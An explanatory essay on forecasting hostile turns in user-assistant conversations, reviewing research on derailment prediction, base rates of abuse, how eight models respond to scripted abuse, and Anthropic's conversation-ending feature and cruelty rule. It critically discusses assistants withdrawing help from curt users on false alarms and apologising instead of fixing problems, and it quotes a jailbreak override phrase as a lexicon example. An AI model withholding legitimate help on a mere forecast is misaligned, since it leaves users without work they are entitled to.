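# Should an AI Assistant Act on Its Own Prediction That a Conversation Is Turning Hostile?

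## What would it mean for an assistant to act on a prediction of hostility?

People sometimes insult or threaten AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, and they also insult one another in conversations where an assistant takes part. Researchers have built systems that estimate, while a conversation is still civil, how likely it is to end in a personal attack. An assistant with access to such an estimate could change how it behaves before any insult occurs.

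Hostility here means insults, threats or contempt aimed at another party in the conversation. It does not include anger, bluntness, criticism of an answer or swearing at a problem, as in "this stupid parser." Derailment is the point at which a civil conversation turns into a personal attack. Early steering is anything an assistant does differently because it predicts hostility that has not yet occurred. Replying to an insult already made, even gently, is not early steering.

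### A message that reads two ways

Suppose a user is debugging code and the assistant has proposed three fixes, none of which worked. The user writes, "Third time. Just answer the question."

There is a decent case for reading the debugging message as a warning. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied the messages that 372 Google developers sent to a coding assistant, and found that conversations with negative sentiment ran to about ten turns, compared with about four for neutral ones. A conversation with three failed fixes fits that pattern. An attack can also come without any earlier rudeness. *Toxicity Ahead* (2025) examined discussions on GitHub, a site where programmers share and discuss code, and found that the comments at which a discussion began to sour contained more second-person address, negation and questions than ordinary comments, and often no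 abuse. This evidence fits only loosely, because it comes from people arguing with each other and the debugging message contains no "you", negation or question. But other researchers have treated the wording as a sign of mistreatment. Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, searched 777,453 English conversations with chatbots for mistreatment of the assistant, and included "just answer the question" in their list of phrases that mark demanding speech.

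The same search gives a reason for doubt. A language model checked 79 of the messages that matched the demanding-speech list and judged only 13 (16.5%) to be genuine demands on the assistant. Harmless prompts asking for a "yes or no" lowered that figure, so it may understate how often this particular phrase signals a genuine demand, though even a genuine demand is not the same as hostility.

Objecting is also a normal part of working with these tools. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collects real sessions with coding agents, which are assistants that edit files and run commands themselves. Users of Anthropic's Claude Code, one such agent, interrupted it or pushed back on 50.2% of prompts. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched 20,574 coding sessions for breakdowns between developer and agent. Most breakdowns had no visible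 resolution in the log, but 91.49% of those that did required an explicit correction from the developer. The researchers found breakdowns by looking for pushback, so the count leaves out problems that developers fixed by hand without comment.

Fury is much rarer than annoyance. Nam and colleagues' software rated about 7% of user turns as negative and about 0.2% as extremely negative. One of their extremely negative examples, "this doesn't work, fix it now!!!!", contains no insult. Read literally, the debugging message contains an accurate count and a reasonable request. It could have come from a user who was becoming abusive or from a busy user who wanted a working fix.

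### Noticing, forecasting and deciding

"This user sounds annoyed", "this user will become abusive" and "the assistant should do something" are separate claims that each need their own evidence, though it is easy to move from one to the next without it.

Noticing concerns the present, as when Nam and colleagues scored messages for sentiment to learn what developers thought of the previous answer. They predicted nothing about the next message. A commercial example is Claude Code, whose source code leaked in spring 2026 and contained a search pattern for "frustration words". Futurism's *Rage Counter* described this as tracking how often users swear. A PCWorld article reposted on longform.social pointed out that the leaked code does not show what Anthropic does with a match. Anthropic may only count the matches.

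A forecast is an estimate, updated after each message, of the probability that the conversation will derail later. Tran, Gangavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?*, write it as

$$\hat{y}_t = P(\text{event} \mid \text{conversation}(t))$$

where the event is a personal attack and conversation(t) is everything the participants have written up to time t. Present tension is evidence about this quantity, but the two can come apart. The debugging user may be thoroughly annoyed and still unlikely to become abusive, because the fourth fix will probably work. In practice forecasting systems blur the difference. As Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2026), in *Wait! There's a Way Out*, observe, developers train them to predict a conversation's last comment from everything before it, which biases them towards picking up immediate tension.

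The trigger is the decision to act on a forecast at a given message. Most systems trigger when the estimated risk exceeds a fixed threshold. Kim and colleagues object that this doesn't allow for waiting, which can be reasonable even when the estimate is fairly high, because a tense moment may pass and the next message will bring more information. Waiting is also risky, since the next message may be the attack. The certainty needed presumably also depends on the action being triggered. Double-checking a fix before sending it requires far less justification than refusing to continue.

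### Who is turning on whom

In the debugging example, any hostility would be from the user toward the assistant. The assistant is then both the target and the one writing the next message, so it has a lot of influence over what happens but is not a neutral party.

The hostility may instead be between people, with the assistant sitting in their group chat or helping one of them draft replies. Tran and colleagues describe two uses of forecasts in such disputes. Forecasts can alert moderators to a discussion that may need them, and a tool called ConvoWizard shows participants how likely their discussion is to derail and whether the reply they are drafting would raise or lower the tension. A person still decides what to post. Nearly all the evidence on forecasting comes from disputes between people, mainly Wikipedia editors and members of Change My View, a debating forum on Reddit. A system trained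 on these disputes has learned how people provoke one another. It is an open question whether the same cues hold when one party is a program that does not insult anyone back, so figures from this research may not apply to a user talking with an assistant.

Sometimes the assistant's own conduct contributes to the hostility. It may keep returning broken fixes, as in the debugging example, where three failed, or it may draft replies that make a dispute worse. Zeng and colleagues found that messages matching their list of hostile phrases followed 3.16% of assistant turns containing an apology and 1.66% of other turns. This is only an association, and difficult conversations could produce both the apologies and the hostility. They still advise treating an apology without an answer as a cue to improve the answer rather than apologise again. In such cases, a prediction of hostility is partly a prediction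 about the assistant's own next few messages, and the obvious remedy is to change those messages instead of managing the user.

### What the assistant could do

The table lists the possible actions roughly in order of how much they impose on the user, with a reply the assistant might give for each in the debugging example.

| Action | What it involves | Sample reply |
|---|---|---|
| Silent adjustment | The assistant changes its tone, length or care without telling the user | "The crash comes from the empty date field, not from the loop. Replace line 40 with the check below." |
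| Open check-in | The assistant names the difficulty and asks about it | "Three fixes have failed. What went wrong with the last one: the same error, or a new one?" |
| Change of subject or approach | The assistant sets the current line of work aside and proposes another | "Let's leave this function alone for now. Could you run the script on just the first row of data?" |
| Soft withdrawal | The assistant steps back from the task but leaves a way to resume | "I'll stop proposing fixes here. Send me the full error log whenever you want to pick this up again." |
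| Hard disengagement | The assistant states unconditionally that it will not continue, with no route back | "I will not continue with this task." |
| Passing the conversation on | Another model or a person takes over | "I'm handing this to a support engineer, who can read what we have written so far." |

*How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes soft withdrawal from hard disengagement by whether the user has a way to return. A reply that closes the present exchange but offers help in a new thread is therefore still soft withdrawal. The paper drew this distinction for assistants that had already received repeated insults. If an assistant withdraws because of a forecast, a user who has only been curt loses help over something that has not happened. The paper's scheme also covers boundary setting, with the example "I can help, but I will not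 engage with insults". The table omits this response because there is no insult yet to set a boundary against, and sending it to the debugging user would amount to an accusation.

Soft withdrawal can look milder than it is. Guey and colleagues record an offer of further help separately from work on the task, since a reply may contain one without the other. The fourth reply in the table offers the user more help but still leaves them without working code.

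The responses are ordered by how much they interrupt the user, not by how open they are about the forecast. Silent adjustment interrupts nobody, but it leaves the user unaware of the forecast, and Tran and colleagues hold that people should know when forecasts affect them. Passing the conversation on is the hardest to place. Handing it to a human engineer means a wait and a stranger reading the conversation, but a change of model can go almost unnoticed. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, from September 2025, announced a plan to route conversations showing signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, which works through a problem at greater length before answering. Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT, explained in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that the switch is temporary and happens message by message, and that ChatGPT tells users which model is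 active when asked. For a user who never asks, this comes close to silent adjustment. OpenAI's plan concerned distress, but the same routing could be used for hostility.

### The case for acting early and the case against

Before a user insults the assistant, the cause of the trouble may still be fixable. A correct fourth fix would finish the debugging user's task and probably end the irritation too. After an insult, the assistant has to deal with the insult as well as the bug. People steer conversations early all the time, and Tran and colleagues start from the observation that a speaker who senses rising tension can choose words more carefully. Assistants seem to have room to do more of this. In the sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns, although users objected to about half of what it did. The mildest kinds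 of early steering also do little harm if the forecast is wrong, since a patient user benefits from a more carefully checked fix too.

However, the assistant can also raise a false alarm by acting in a conversation that would have stayed civil. It might ask a busy user who wants a working fix how things are going, or end the conversation, because other people who wrote similar messages later became abusive. Kim and colleagues warn that needless intervention can disrupt legitimate disagreement and feel intrusive. They cite an earlier user study of a derailment-warning tool in which 62% of users reported false alarms as a common issue. Those users were in discussions with other people, but there is no obvious reason why someone debugging code would be more forgiving. Acting early can also cause the hostility it was meant to prevent. A check-in delays the answer for a person who has just asked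 for a straight one, and if that person then snaps, the prediction will look correct even if the check-in provoked them. It is also questionable whether the assistant has the standing to treat someone differently because of something they have not done and may never have considered doing.

### Counting right and wrong triggers

Suppose a system that predicts hostility operates in 1,000 conversations with an assistant, and 10 of them derail. The base rate of hostility is then 1%. If the system triggers before the attack in 8 of those 10, its recall is 80%. If it also triggers in 99 of the 990 conversations that stay civil, its false positive rate is 10%. Of its 107 triggers, 8 are correct, so its precision is about 7%.

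If 500 of the 1,000 conversations derail instead, the same system, with the same recall and false positive rate, triggers correctly 400 times and wrongly 50 times. Its precision rises to 89%, but only because hostility is more common. This matters because the main forecasting benchmarks contain equal numbers of derailing and civil conversations, which is very different from ordinary use of an assistant. The 1% in the illustration is invented, though not absurd. Zeng and colleagues estimate that 0.90% of user messages in their data mistreated the assistant. That figure counts messages rather than conversations, includes attempts to pressure the assistant into breaking its rules, and comes from a site where people go to test and compare models.

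None of these measures shows whether acting helped. When an assistant steps in and the conversation ends calmly, the steering may have worked or the alarm may have been false, and the log looks the same either way. To tell the two apart, a developer needs a holdout, a random share of flagged conversations in which the system deliberately does nothing. If hostility is as common in the conversations where the assistant acted as in the holdout, the steering achieved nothing, and if it is more common, the steering made things worse.

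## How often do users turn hostile to assistants, and what comes before it?

The 1% base rate above is an illustration. The closest thing to a measurement comes from Zeng and colleagues, whose dataset contains about 1.5 million messages that users sent to 25 chatbots from April to August 2023.

### Counting hostile messages

Zeng and colleagues ran two detectors over every user message. One was a lexicon, a set of search patterns in eight categories: profanity, insults, threats, identity hate, demanding speech, false claims of authority, sexual requests and jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its rules, such as "ignore all previous instructions"). The other was OpenAI's moderation filter, a classifier that labels text with categories such as harassment, hate and sexual content.

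The two detectors barely agree. The filter labelled only 3,240 of the 31,755 messages that matched the lexicon as harassment or hate. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.12. The detectors disagree because they pick up different things. A jailbreak usually contains no toxic words, so the filter doesn't flag it. A request for a racist story does set off the filter, but the user isn't attacking the assistant.

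To correct for these errors, Zeng and colleagues had a language model judge samples of the flagged messages, then scaled each group by the share the model judged genuine. The table shows this calculation with rounded results.

| Which detector flagged the message | Messages | Share judged genuine | Estimated mistreatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexicon only | 28,515 | 39.5% | 11,300 |
| Both | 3,240 | 35.0% | 1,100 |
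| Moderation filter only | 13,244 | 8.1% | 1,100 |
| Total | 44,999 | | 13,500, or 0.90% of all user messages |

Most of that 0.90% is jailbreaks and sexual requests, which are not hostility in the sense used here. Multiplying the raw rates for profanity, insults, threats and identity hate by the share of each that the judge accepted gives about 0.13% of messages. Adding the attacks that only the filter caught brings the figure to roughly 0.2%, or one message in 500.

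This number is rough. The model used as a judge accepted 9 of 78 profanity matches as genuine. When one of the researchers re-marked 55 of those matches without seeing the judge's verdicts, the researcher accepted 9 and the judge had accepted 6. The detectors also miss some mistreatment. The same researcher read 29 messages that neither detector had flagged and found mistreatment in 4. All 4 involved sexual or role-play pressure, and none was an insult.

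### Why a model-comparison site is unusual

The model-comparison site is Chatbot Arena, though some of the conversations came from a public demo of the Vicuna model. Many visitors came to see what they could make a model do. Over a third of the messages that matched the lexicon were exact copies of earlier ones, largely because people pasted in jailbreaks already in circulation. Zeng and colleagues warn against treating their rates as typical of deployed assistants.

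Ordinary use probably involves fewer jailbreak attempts than the Arena conversations, but it could involve more insults. Someone comparing two chatbots for fun has little reason to lose their temper over a wrong answer, whereas someone debugging code after three failed fixes has work to finish. The Arena conversations were also very short. Only 30% reached a second user message, so the rest had no later message to forecast.

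Rates vary widely even within this one dataset. The filter flagged harassment or hate in 0.54% of conversations with claude-1, an early Anthropic model, and in 7.21% of those with fastchat-t5-3b, a small open model. Most of the variation came from who used each model and what they wanted from it, rather than from how much the model provoked them. Zeng and colleagues separated each user's opening message, which the model could not have provoked, from everything that came after a reply. The share of opening messages flagged ranged from 0.20% to 7.03% across models, a 36-fold difference that fell to 15-fold once they removed duplicate prompts. After a reply, the range was only 0.34% to 2.26%.

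This comparison relies on the filter alone, which mostly catches toxic material that users request, so it doesn't establish that insults to the assistant vary as widely. Still, a developer who used another product's base rate could be off by a factor of ten, and the precision of any trigger depends heavily on that rate.

### Opening moves and accumulating frustration

Jailbreaks and insults occur at different points in a conversation. Zeng and colleagues grouped jailbreaks with demanding speech and false claims of authority as "coercive" messages. These made up 1.14% of opening messages, fell to 0.53% of second messages and rose only to 0.74% by the twelfth. People who want to break a model's rules tend to write their prompt before the conversation starts.

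A forecaster cannot predict a jailbreak in the opening message, because there is no earlier conversation to base an estimate on. At best, a system could detect the jailbreak when it arrives.

The rate of matches for profanity, insults, threats and identity hate followed a different course. It dipped after the opening message, then rose by 63% between the second message and the twelfth, reaching 1.25%. This rise could have appeared because angry users kept talking longer than contented ones, so the researchers also looked only at conversations with at least twelve user messages. In that fixed group, the rate still rose, from 0.53% to 1.25%. They interpreted the rise as frustration building up over a session. If they are right, a forecaster could find warning signs before the insult, and an assistant could act on them.

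Part of the climb could be swearing by characters in a story, or at a bug, rather than hostility toward the assistant. Nearly nine in ten of the matches in this group are profanity, and the judge found that most profanity matches were not aimed at the assistant. Some came from fiction and role-play, which may well get cruder as a story goes on. The researchers did not check whether the lexicon was as accurate at the twelfth message as at the second.

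### What follows an apology

The most useful clue for an assistant is whether its own previous message contained an apology. Across all 721,020 cases in which a user replied to the assistant, Zeng and colleagues found that 3.16% of user messages matched the lexicon after an apology, compared with 1.66% otherwise. That is about fifteen extra matches per thousand apologies, and roughly 97% of apologies were followed by no match.

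They then expressed the difference as an odds ratio. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so the two percentages give

$$\frac{0.0316/0.9684}{0.0166/0.9834} \approx 1.9$$

An odds ratio of 1 would mean that apologies made no difference to the prediction. For both apologies and refusals, the researchers added other possible explanations to the calculation one group at a time to see how much of the association remained.

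| What the calculation takes into account | Odds ratio after an apology | Odds ratio after a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Apology alone, or refusal alone | 1.94 | 2.17 |
| Apology and refusal together | 1.58 | 1.85 |
| Also hedging, length of the assistant's message, position in the conversation and conversation length | 1.56 | 1.97 |
| Also whether the user's previous message matched | 1.25 | 1.72 |

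The association for apologies first drops sharply when the analysis includes refusals, presumably because the two so often occur together, as in "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." It drops sharply again when the analysis includes the user's previous message. A user whose last message matched the lexicon had about 27 times the odds of matching again, by far the largest association in the analysis. Some apologies are replies to a user who is already angry and stays angry, and accounting for this removes about half of the association for apologies on the logarithmic scale used in the calculation.

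That factor of 27 is of little use for early steering, because a prediction based on the first insult comes too late to prevent it. A developer who tested a forecaster on all hostile messages together could easily overestimate how well it predicts the first one in a conversation.

This is still only an association, because nobody assigned apologies at random and a difficult conversation could produce both apologies and hostility. To test other explanations, Zeng and colleagues repeated the analysis without replies to refusals and still found the association (an odds ratio of 1.62), as they did when they left out every conversation containing a jailbreak (1.52). Neither check accounts for ordinary difficulty, which is the most plausible explanation in the debugging example.

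The outcome is also broader than hostility. The lexicon's patterns for demanding speech include "stop apologizing", which a user is unlikely to write unless the assistant has apologised. This overlap doesn't account for the whole finding, because the odds ratio rose to 1.69 when the researchers dropped demanding speech along with profanity and identity hate. However, about nine in ten matches in the remaining categories are jailbreaks or sexual requests. The filter also showed an association, with an odds ratio of 2.19, but it mostly catches requests for toxic material. So apologies precede more pushing against the model in general, but the evidence that they precede more insults is weaker than the headline figure suggests.

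The relationship reverses when whole models are compared. Across 24 models, those that apologised more received less harassment after their replies (correlation −0.47). The two results are compatible. Within a conversation, an apology often follows something going wrong. A model that apologises often has probably had more training in how to treat users, so it may frustrate users less overall and attract calmer users. A developer who looked only at the comparison between models might decide to train in more apologies, but the within-conversation results don't support doing so.

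Zeng and colleagues suspect that assistants often apologize instead of fixing the problem. Training on human preferences may have taught models to placate dissatisfied users with a quick "sorry" whether or not they can help. In a sample of 53 genuine apologies, 30 came with a refusal or a non-answer and 23 with a substantive reply. A real test of the idea would check whether users reacted worse to the first group, but the sample is far too small for that. Longer assistant messages preceded less hostility, which is a weak reason to doubt that an assistant should say less when a conversation grows tense. This is also only an association, and it would take experiments to show whether an assistant's conduct causes hostility.

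Refusals have a larger odds ratio than apologies once the other factors are included, and their odds ratio shrinks less when the user's previous message is added. On Chatbot Arena, this can easily happen without users losing their temper. A user asks for explicit material, the model declines, and the user tries again with a jailbreak, which the lexicon counts as hostile. Refusing an ordinary request may have quite different consequences.

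### One user in three

A much larger figure circulated in November 2026. According to a company called Searchable, 33% of US chatbot users "have sworn at or insulted ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude in the past year" (quoted in NEWStalk 870's *Are you mean to your AI chatbot?*). Several news reports call the work a survey, but *近三分之一美國用戶罵 AI 機器人 Anthropic 新規遏止惡意行為* (葉, 2026) describes an analysis of millions of anonymised messages that US users sent to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and similar services between September 2025 and September 2026. Neither 葉 nor NEWStalk 870 gives the number of users or explains how Searchable obtained their messages.

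One in three users and one in 500 messages sound like descriptions of different worlds, but they can both be true. A person enters Searchable's count by swearing or hurling an insult once in a year, however many civil messages they send. Suppose that every message has a 1 in 500 chance of being hostile and that a user sends 200 messages a year. The chance of at least one hostile message is then

$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{500}\right)^{200} \approx 33\%$$

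The close match is a coincidence of the chosen numbers. Real hostility clusters in certain people and at certain times, so a given share of hostile messages comes from a smaller share of users than it would if hostility were spread evenly. But the arithmetic shows why the 33% can't serve as a base rate for a forecaster. The system has to decide about one conversation at a time, and even a user who snaps once a year is civil in nearly all of their conversations.

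Searchable's definition is also looser than the one used here. It reports 19.1 derogatory words per 10,000 words, and NEWStalk 870 says the measure counts swear words and slurs. A user who types "this damn parser" could add to that count without insulting anyone.

Surveys give very different estimates of how many people have been hostile to a chatbot. heise online's *Men insult AI bots* covers a poll by Bitkom, a German industry association, in which 6% of 1,005 respondents said they had insulted their chatbot. TechRadar's *I almost always say thanks to ChatGPT* covers one by Tidio, a company that sells customer-service chatbots, in which most people said they had sworn at a chatbot at least once. Part of the gap surely comes from the wording, since swearing is more common than insulting and people may be readier to admit to it.

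According to 葉, 52% of the hostile messages in Searchable's data followed an ignored instruction, a wrong or invented answer, or a misread request. Another 8% came after the chatbot refused on safety grounds or lectured the user. That small share is compatible with the strong association between refusals and hostility on Chatbot Arena, because Searchable started from hostile messages and looked back at their causes, while Zeng and colleagues started from refusals and looked at the next message. If refusals are rare in everyday use, they can account for few hostile messages in total even if each refusal is more likely to provoke hostility than a wrong answer.

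Searchable also found that chatbots resolved 24% of problems when the user had been insulting and 35% when the user had not. NEWStalk 870 concludes that politeness gets results. Politeness might help, but difficult problems also make people swear, and a problem that remains unsolved after several attempts is less likely to be solved on the next one, however the user phrases the request.

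## What do assistants do now when a user becomes hostile?

When a user insults them, some assistants keep working, some pause and offer to resume later, and some say they are finished. Guey and colleagues compared these reactions in July 2026 by giving eight models the same scripted abuse. Anthropic has written rules on when Claude may end a conversation and on how users may treat it. Nearly all of these reactions and rules are based on what a user has already done rather than on a forecast.

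### Eight models and the same abusive user

In the main test, a simulated user sent five messages about one harmless task. The first was a neutral request, the second expressed frustration, the third insulted the assistant, and the last two were personally abusive. Guey and colleagues wrote eight of these scripts, two each for coding, factual questions, planning and writing. They ran each script three times in English and three times in Chinese, which gave 48 conversations per model and 384 in all. In another 64 conversations, the user stayed frustrated but never insulted the assistant.

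The researchers fixed the user's messages in advance, so the abuse came at set points regardless of the quality of the model's replies. The test can therefore show how a model responds to an insult, but not whether a better second reply would have prevented it.

Three other language models acted as judges and labelled every reply, and the majority label was used. Human coders checked 872 replies from six of the eight models. The judges agreed well with the humans on hard disengagement, with an F1 score of 0.84 (F1 accounts for both missed and mistaken labels, and 1 is perfect agreement). On soft withdrawal, the score was only 0.64 to 0.68. People also found soft withdrawal harder to identify. When two coders labelled late replies from the other two models, Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.82 for hard disengagement and 0.69 for soft withdrawal.

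The table counts replies to the fifth message, out of 48 for each model.

| Model | Hard disengagement | Soft withdrawal | Said help was available | Worked on the task | Addressed the user's tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24 | 12 | 15 | 6 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 | 11 | 21 | 12 | 11 |
| Qwen3 Max | 13 | 17 | 24 | 16 | 18 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 10 | 12 | 25 | 11 | 7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 42 | 48 | 7 | 47 |
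| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 31 | 48 | 8 | 31 |
| Grok 4.5 | 0 | 14 | 48 | 44 | 36 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 3 | 40 | 38 | 36 |

Across all eight models, 62 of the 384 final replies were hard disengagements and 142 were soft withdrawals. In the other 180, nearly half, the assistant did not step back, even after three abusive messages in a row. Language made little difference overall, with 30 hard disengagements in English and 32 in Chinese.

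The differences between models are too large to be explained by chance. The researchers shuffled the model labels among matched conversations 100,000 times, and the rates never varied as much between models as they did in the real data. A model that scored zero might still give up occasionally, since one that gives up in 5% of such conversations has about a one-in-twelve chance of getting through 48 of them without doing so.

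### Offering help and giving it

Gemini's final replies were typically short, such as "Understood. I will leave the conversation here." None of the 48 mentioned the user's tone. A user who gets such a reply learns that Gemini has stopped helping, but not why or what would get it to resume.

Claude Fable 5 addressed the user's behaviour in 47 of its 48 final replies and said in all 48 that it was still available to help, but it worked on the task in only 7. Claude Opus 4.8 also offered help in 48 replies and worked on the task in 8. GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.5 each addressed the user's tone in 36 replies, but GPT-5.5 did some work in 38 and Grok 4.5 in 44, so a model can object to abuse and still work on the task.

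The judges read only the user's latest message and the reply, so they may have missed work that made sense only in light of earlier messages. They also did not check whether the work was correct. These weaknesses could change the figures somewhat, but they are unlikely to explain a gap between 7 replies and 44.

There is a case for pausing the work after sustained abuse, as Claude Fable 5 does, because the pause gives the user a reason to stop. Pausing would be a poor way to steer a conversation early, because the debugging user hasn't been abusive.

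These results may not describe the assistants that people use today. The researchers reached the models through an API, the connection developers use to build software on a model, and added no instructions. The companies' apps may give their models extra instructions about difficult users. Anthropic and OpenAI have also released newer models since July, and behaviour can change a lot between versions. GPT-5.5 never stated unconditionally that it would stop, but GPT-5.6 Sol, one version number later, did so in nearly a third of its final replies.

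### How long assistants put up with abuse

In the 384 conversations that rose to abuse, the first insult came in the user's third message. No model announced an end to the conversation (a hard disengagement) in any of its first three replies. There were 4 hard disengagements in reply to the fourth message and 62 in reply to the fifth. In these conversations, hard disengagement was therefore a slow response to the user's conduct.

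Of the 4 early hard disengagements, 3 came from DeepSeek V4 Pro and 1 from Qwen3 Max. The script continued to send user messages, and in 3 of those 4 conversations the model's next reply was not a hard disengagement, although the user was still being abusive. Telling a user that the conversation is over has little effect if the user can send another message.

Only one of the 64 conversations with a frustrated but civil user ended with a hard disengagement, even though the user had not insulted the assistant. On the same two tasks, 11 of 96 abusive conversations ended that way. Guey and colleagues warn against attributing the difference to abuse alone, because the two sets of messages also differed in wording and repetition. Still, the single case is close to what a false alarm would look like to a user. It is unclear from the reply whether the model had in some sense anticipated abuse or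 had merely reacted to a series of complaints.

Assistants may still respond early in ways these results don't capture. The coding scheme left out apology, empathy, humour and de-escalation. When the user became frustrated in the second message, a model could have checked its code more carefully or asked what had gone wrong, and the published figures would not show it. The paper also reports timing only for hard disengagement, so some models may have begun to disengage in milder ways before the first insult.

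The researchers have put all the replies in a public repository. Another team could count the open check-ins and changes of approach in the second replies without running new conversations. They would learn how models respond to visible frustration, but not whether those responses work, because the scripted user could not be calmed. The scripts would also be unsuitable for testing forecasts, because frustration always led to abuse in the main test, whereas most people who are annoyed with an assistant never insult it.

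### Claude's power to end a conversation

The models in that test could say they were leaving, but they could not end the conversation. In August 2025 Anthropic gave two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the ability to do so. Anthropic's explanation, as Roth reported in *Claude AI will end ‘persistently harmful or abusive user interactions’*, was that such conversations made Claude show "apparent distress". The company described the feature as part of its exploratory work on model welfare, which concerns whether AI systems have interests that people should consider.

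Claude may end a conversation only as a last resort, after several refusals and attempts to redirect the user have failed (Goa, 2026, *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects*). Anthropic expected that the vast majority of users would never see this happen. The feature applies to conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, and in Claude Code, according to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic Says You Can't Be Cruel to Claude Anymore* (2026).

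The feature applies only when a user behaves badly and continues after Claude has tried to redirect the conversation. A high predicted chance of hostility would not meet these conditions, and neither would a first insult.

One of these conditions does depend on a prediction. Goa reports that Claude will not end the conversation if the user seems at risk of harming themselves or someone else. This concern would be stronger if an assistant withdrew because it predicted hostility, since people in a crisis can be curt, angry or accusing. A system that stepped back at the first signs of tension could abandon some of the users who most need a reply. Any such system would have to weigh the predicted hostility against the risk of harm.

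Goa points out that Anthropic has not published how often Claude uses the feature, so it is hard to judge how well the feature works. Besides the total, a developer would want to know how many of those conversations involved sustained abuse and how many involved a user who was merely furious about a wrong answer. It would also help to know how often Claude's earlier attempts to redirect the conversation end the abuse. If they usually do, that is evidence that a change of approach can work even after hostility has begun, and if they usually fail, Claude may be trying them too late.

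### A rule against cruelty to models

Anthropic later added a rule to its *Usage Policy* that users must not "engage in sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". The company announced this and other changes in its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), published on 8 October, and they took effect on 12 November. The rule is a single line at the end of a list that also covers bullying people and promoting self-harm.

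Anthropic means the rule to be narrow. CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* quotes the company's explanation that it applies to extreme cases of users being repeatedly cruel "with no discernible purpose". The rule exempts common forms of frustration and pushback, dark themes in fiction, and the testing of models. The debugging user is plainly within the rules. Someone who insults Claude once over a broken fix is most likely within them too, because one insult is hostile in the sense used here but hardly sustained.

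Tech Times UK notes that the announcement sets no precise threshold for cruelty. A forecast cannot show that a user has crossed any such threshold, because behaviour becomes sustained only after it has gone on for some time. Anthropic also has to judge whether the cruelty had a purpose, which may be difficult when a researcher testing the model and a user tormenting it for fun type the same words.

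Press reports conflicted on the penalty. The headline of Kimmins (2026), *AI Giant Bans Users Who Bully Its Chatbot*, says Anthropic bans users, but Sood (2026) notes in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude* that the company's wording does not explicitly mention bans. Part of the confusion is that "ban" can mean forbidding the behaviour or shutting out the person.

Sood is right about the line on cruelty, which names no penalty. But the introduction to Anthropic's policy, which applies to every rule in it, allows the company to warn anyone it suspects of a violation, or to throttle, limit, suspend or terminate their access. Anthropic can therefore ban a user for cruelty to Claude, though it may not intend to. Tech Times UK reports that ending the conversation remains the main form of enforcement. Citing The Verge, it adds that Anthropic had not confirmed whether repeat offenders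 could lose their accounts.

Anthropic does ban users for other reasons. Its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) counts 1.45 million banned accounts for July to December 2025. Those bans came before the rule on cruelty existed, so they don't show how often the new rule will lead to a ban.

The policy allows Anthropic to act on suspicion, which is different from acting on a forecast. A suspicion concerns something the user may already have done, so the company can check it against the conversation log. It cannot check a forecast of hostility this way, because the hostility has not happened yet.

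Two other rules in the policy could affect a business that wanted to build hostility forecasting with Claude. One forbids systems that infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. The other forbids using models to rate individuals on their trustworthiness or social behaviour without notification or consent. Both are in a section on surveillance, censorship and law enforcement that generally allows content moderation, so Anthropic probably did not write them with customer-service chatbots in mind.

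Even so, a system that secretly scored each customer's likelihood of becoming abusive would come close to breaking the rule on ratings. Forecasting hostility in one conversation and discarding the forecast afterward seems easier to defend than attaching a score to a customer's account. The policy governs people and businesses that use Anthropic's products, so it would not by itself prevent Anthropic from forecasting hostility in its own apps.

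### Moving a tense conversation to another model

OpenAI's plan to move conversations that show acute distress to a reasoning model is closer to early steering. The system responds to signs already in the user's messages, presumably to prevent something worse. A version for hostility would look for rising tension and pass the next message to a more careful model while the user was still civil.

Because the switch is temporary, a false alarm might do little more than delay the user's answer. If the trouble began with three broken fixes, a model that spends longer on the problem might also produce a fourth that works.

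The benefit of moving a tense conversation to another model depends on how that model treats people who are annoyed with it. Even two models from the same company can respond very differently to abuse. GPT-5.5 was still working on the task in 38 of its 48 final replies, compared with 12 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer who moved tense conversations from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol would be sending the users most likely to become abusive to the model more likely to stop helping them.

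## How well can a model tell that a conversation will turn hostile?

Steering a tense conversation early, such as by moving it to another model, only helps if the system picks the right conversations. When Tran and colleagues compared 13 models in July 2025, the best one flagged about three quarters of the conversations that later derailed, but also about a third of those that stayed civil. The conversations were arguments between people on Reddit, and half of them ended in an attack.

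### Forecasting one message at a time

A forecaster updates its estimate of the risk after every message. The usual rule for turning these estimates into triggers is

$$g_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \hat{y}_t > T \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\hat{y}_t$ is the forecast after message t, T is a fixed threshold, and $g_t = 1$ means that the system triggers.

Researchers score whole conversations rather than single forecasts. If the system triggers at least once before an attack, it has caught the attack. If it triggers at least once in a conversation that stays civil, that is a false alarm, even if the forecast drops again after the next message. Long conversations therefore give a forecaster more chances to be wrong. Suppose it had a 5% chance of wrongly crossing the threshold after any given message. Over ten civil messages, the chance of at least one false alarm would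 be

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\%$$

A forecaster's errors within a conversation are not fully independent, because a message that misleads the forecaster stays in the conversation and can mislead it again. Even so, a small error rate per message can add up to a large one per conversation.

Researchers also report the mean horizon, which is how many messages before the attack the system first triggers, averaged over the attacks it catches. A long horizon alone doesn't make a system good, because one that triggered at the first message of every conversation would have the longest possible horizon but couldn't tell hostile conversations from civil ones.

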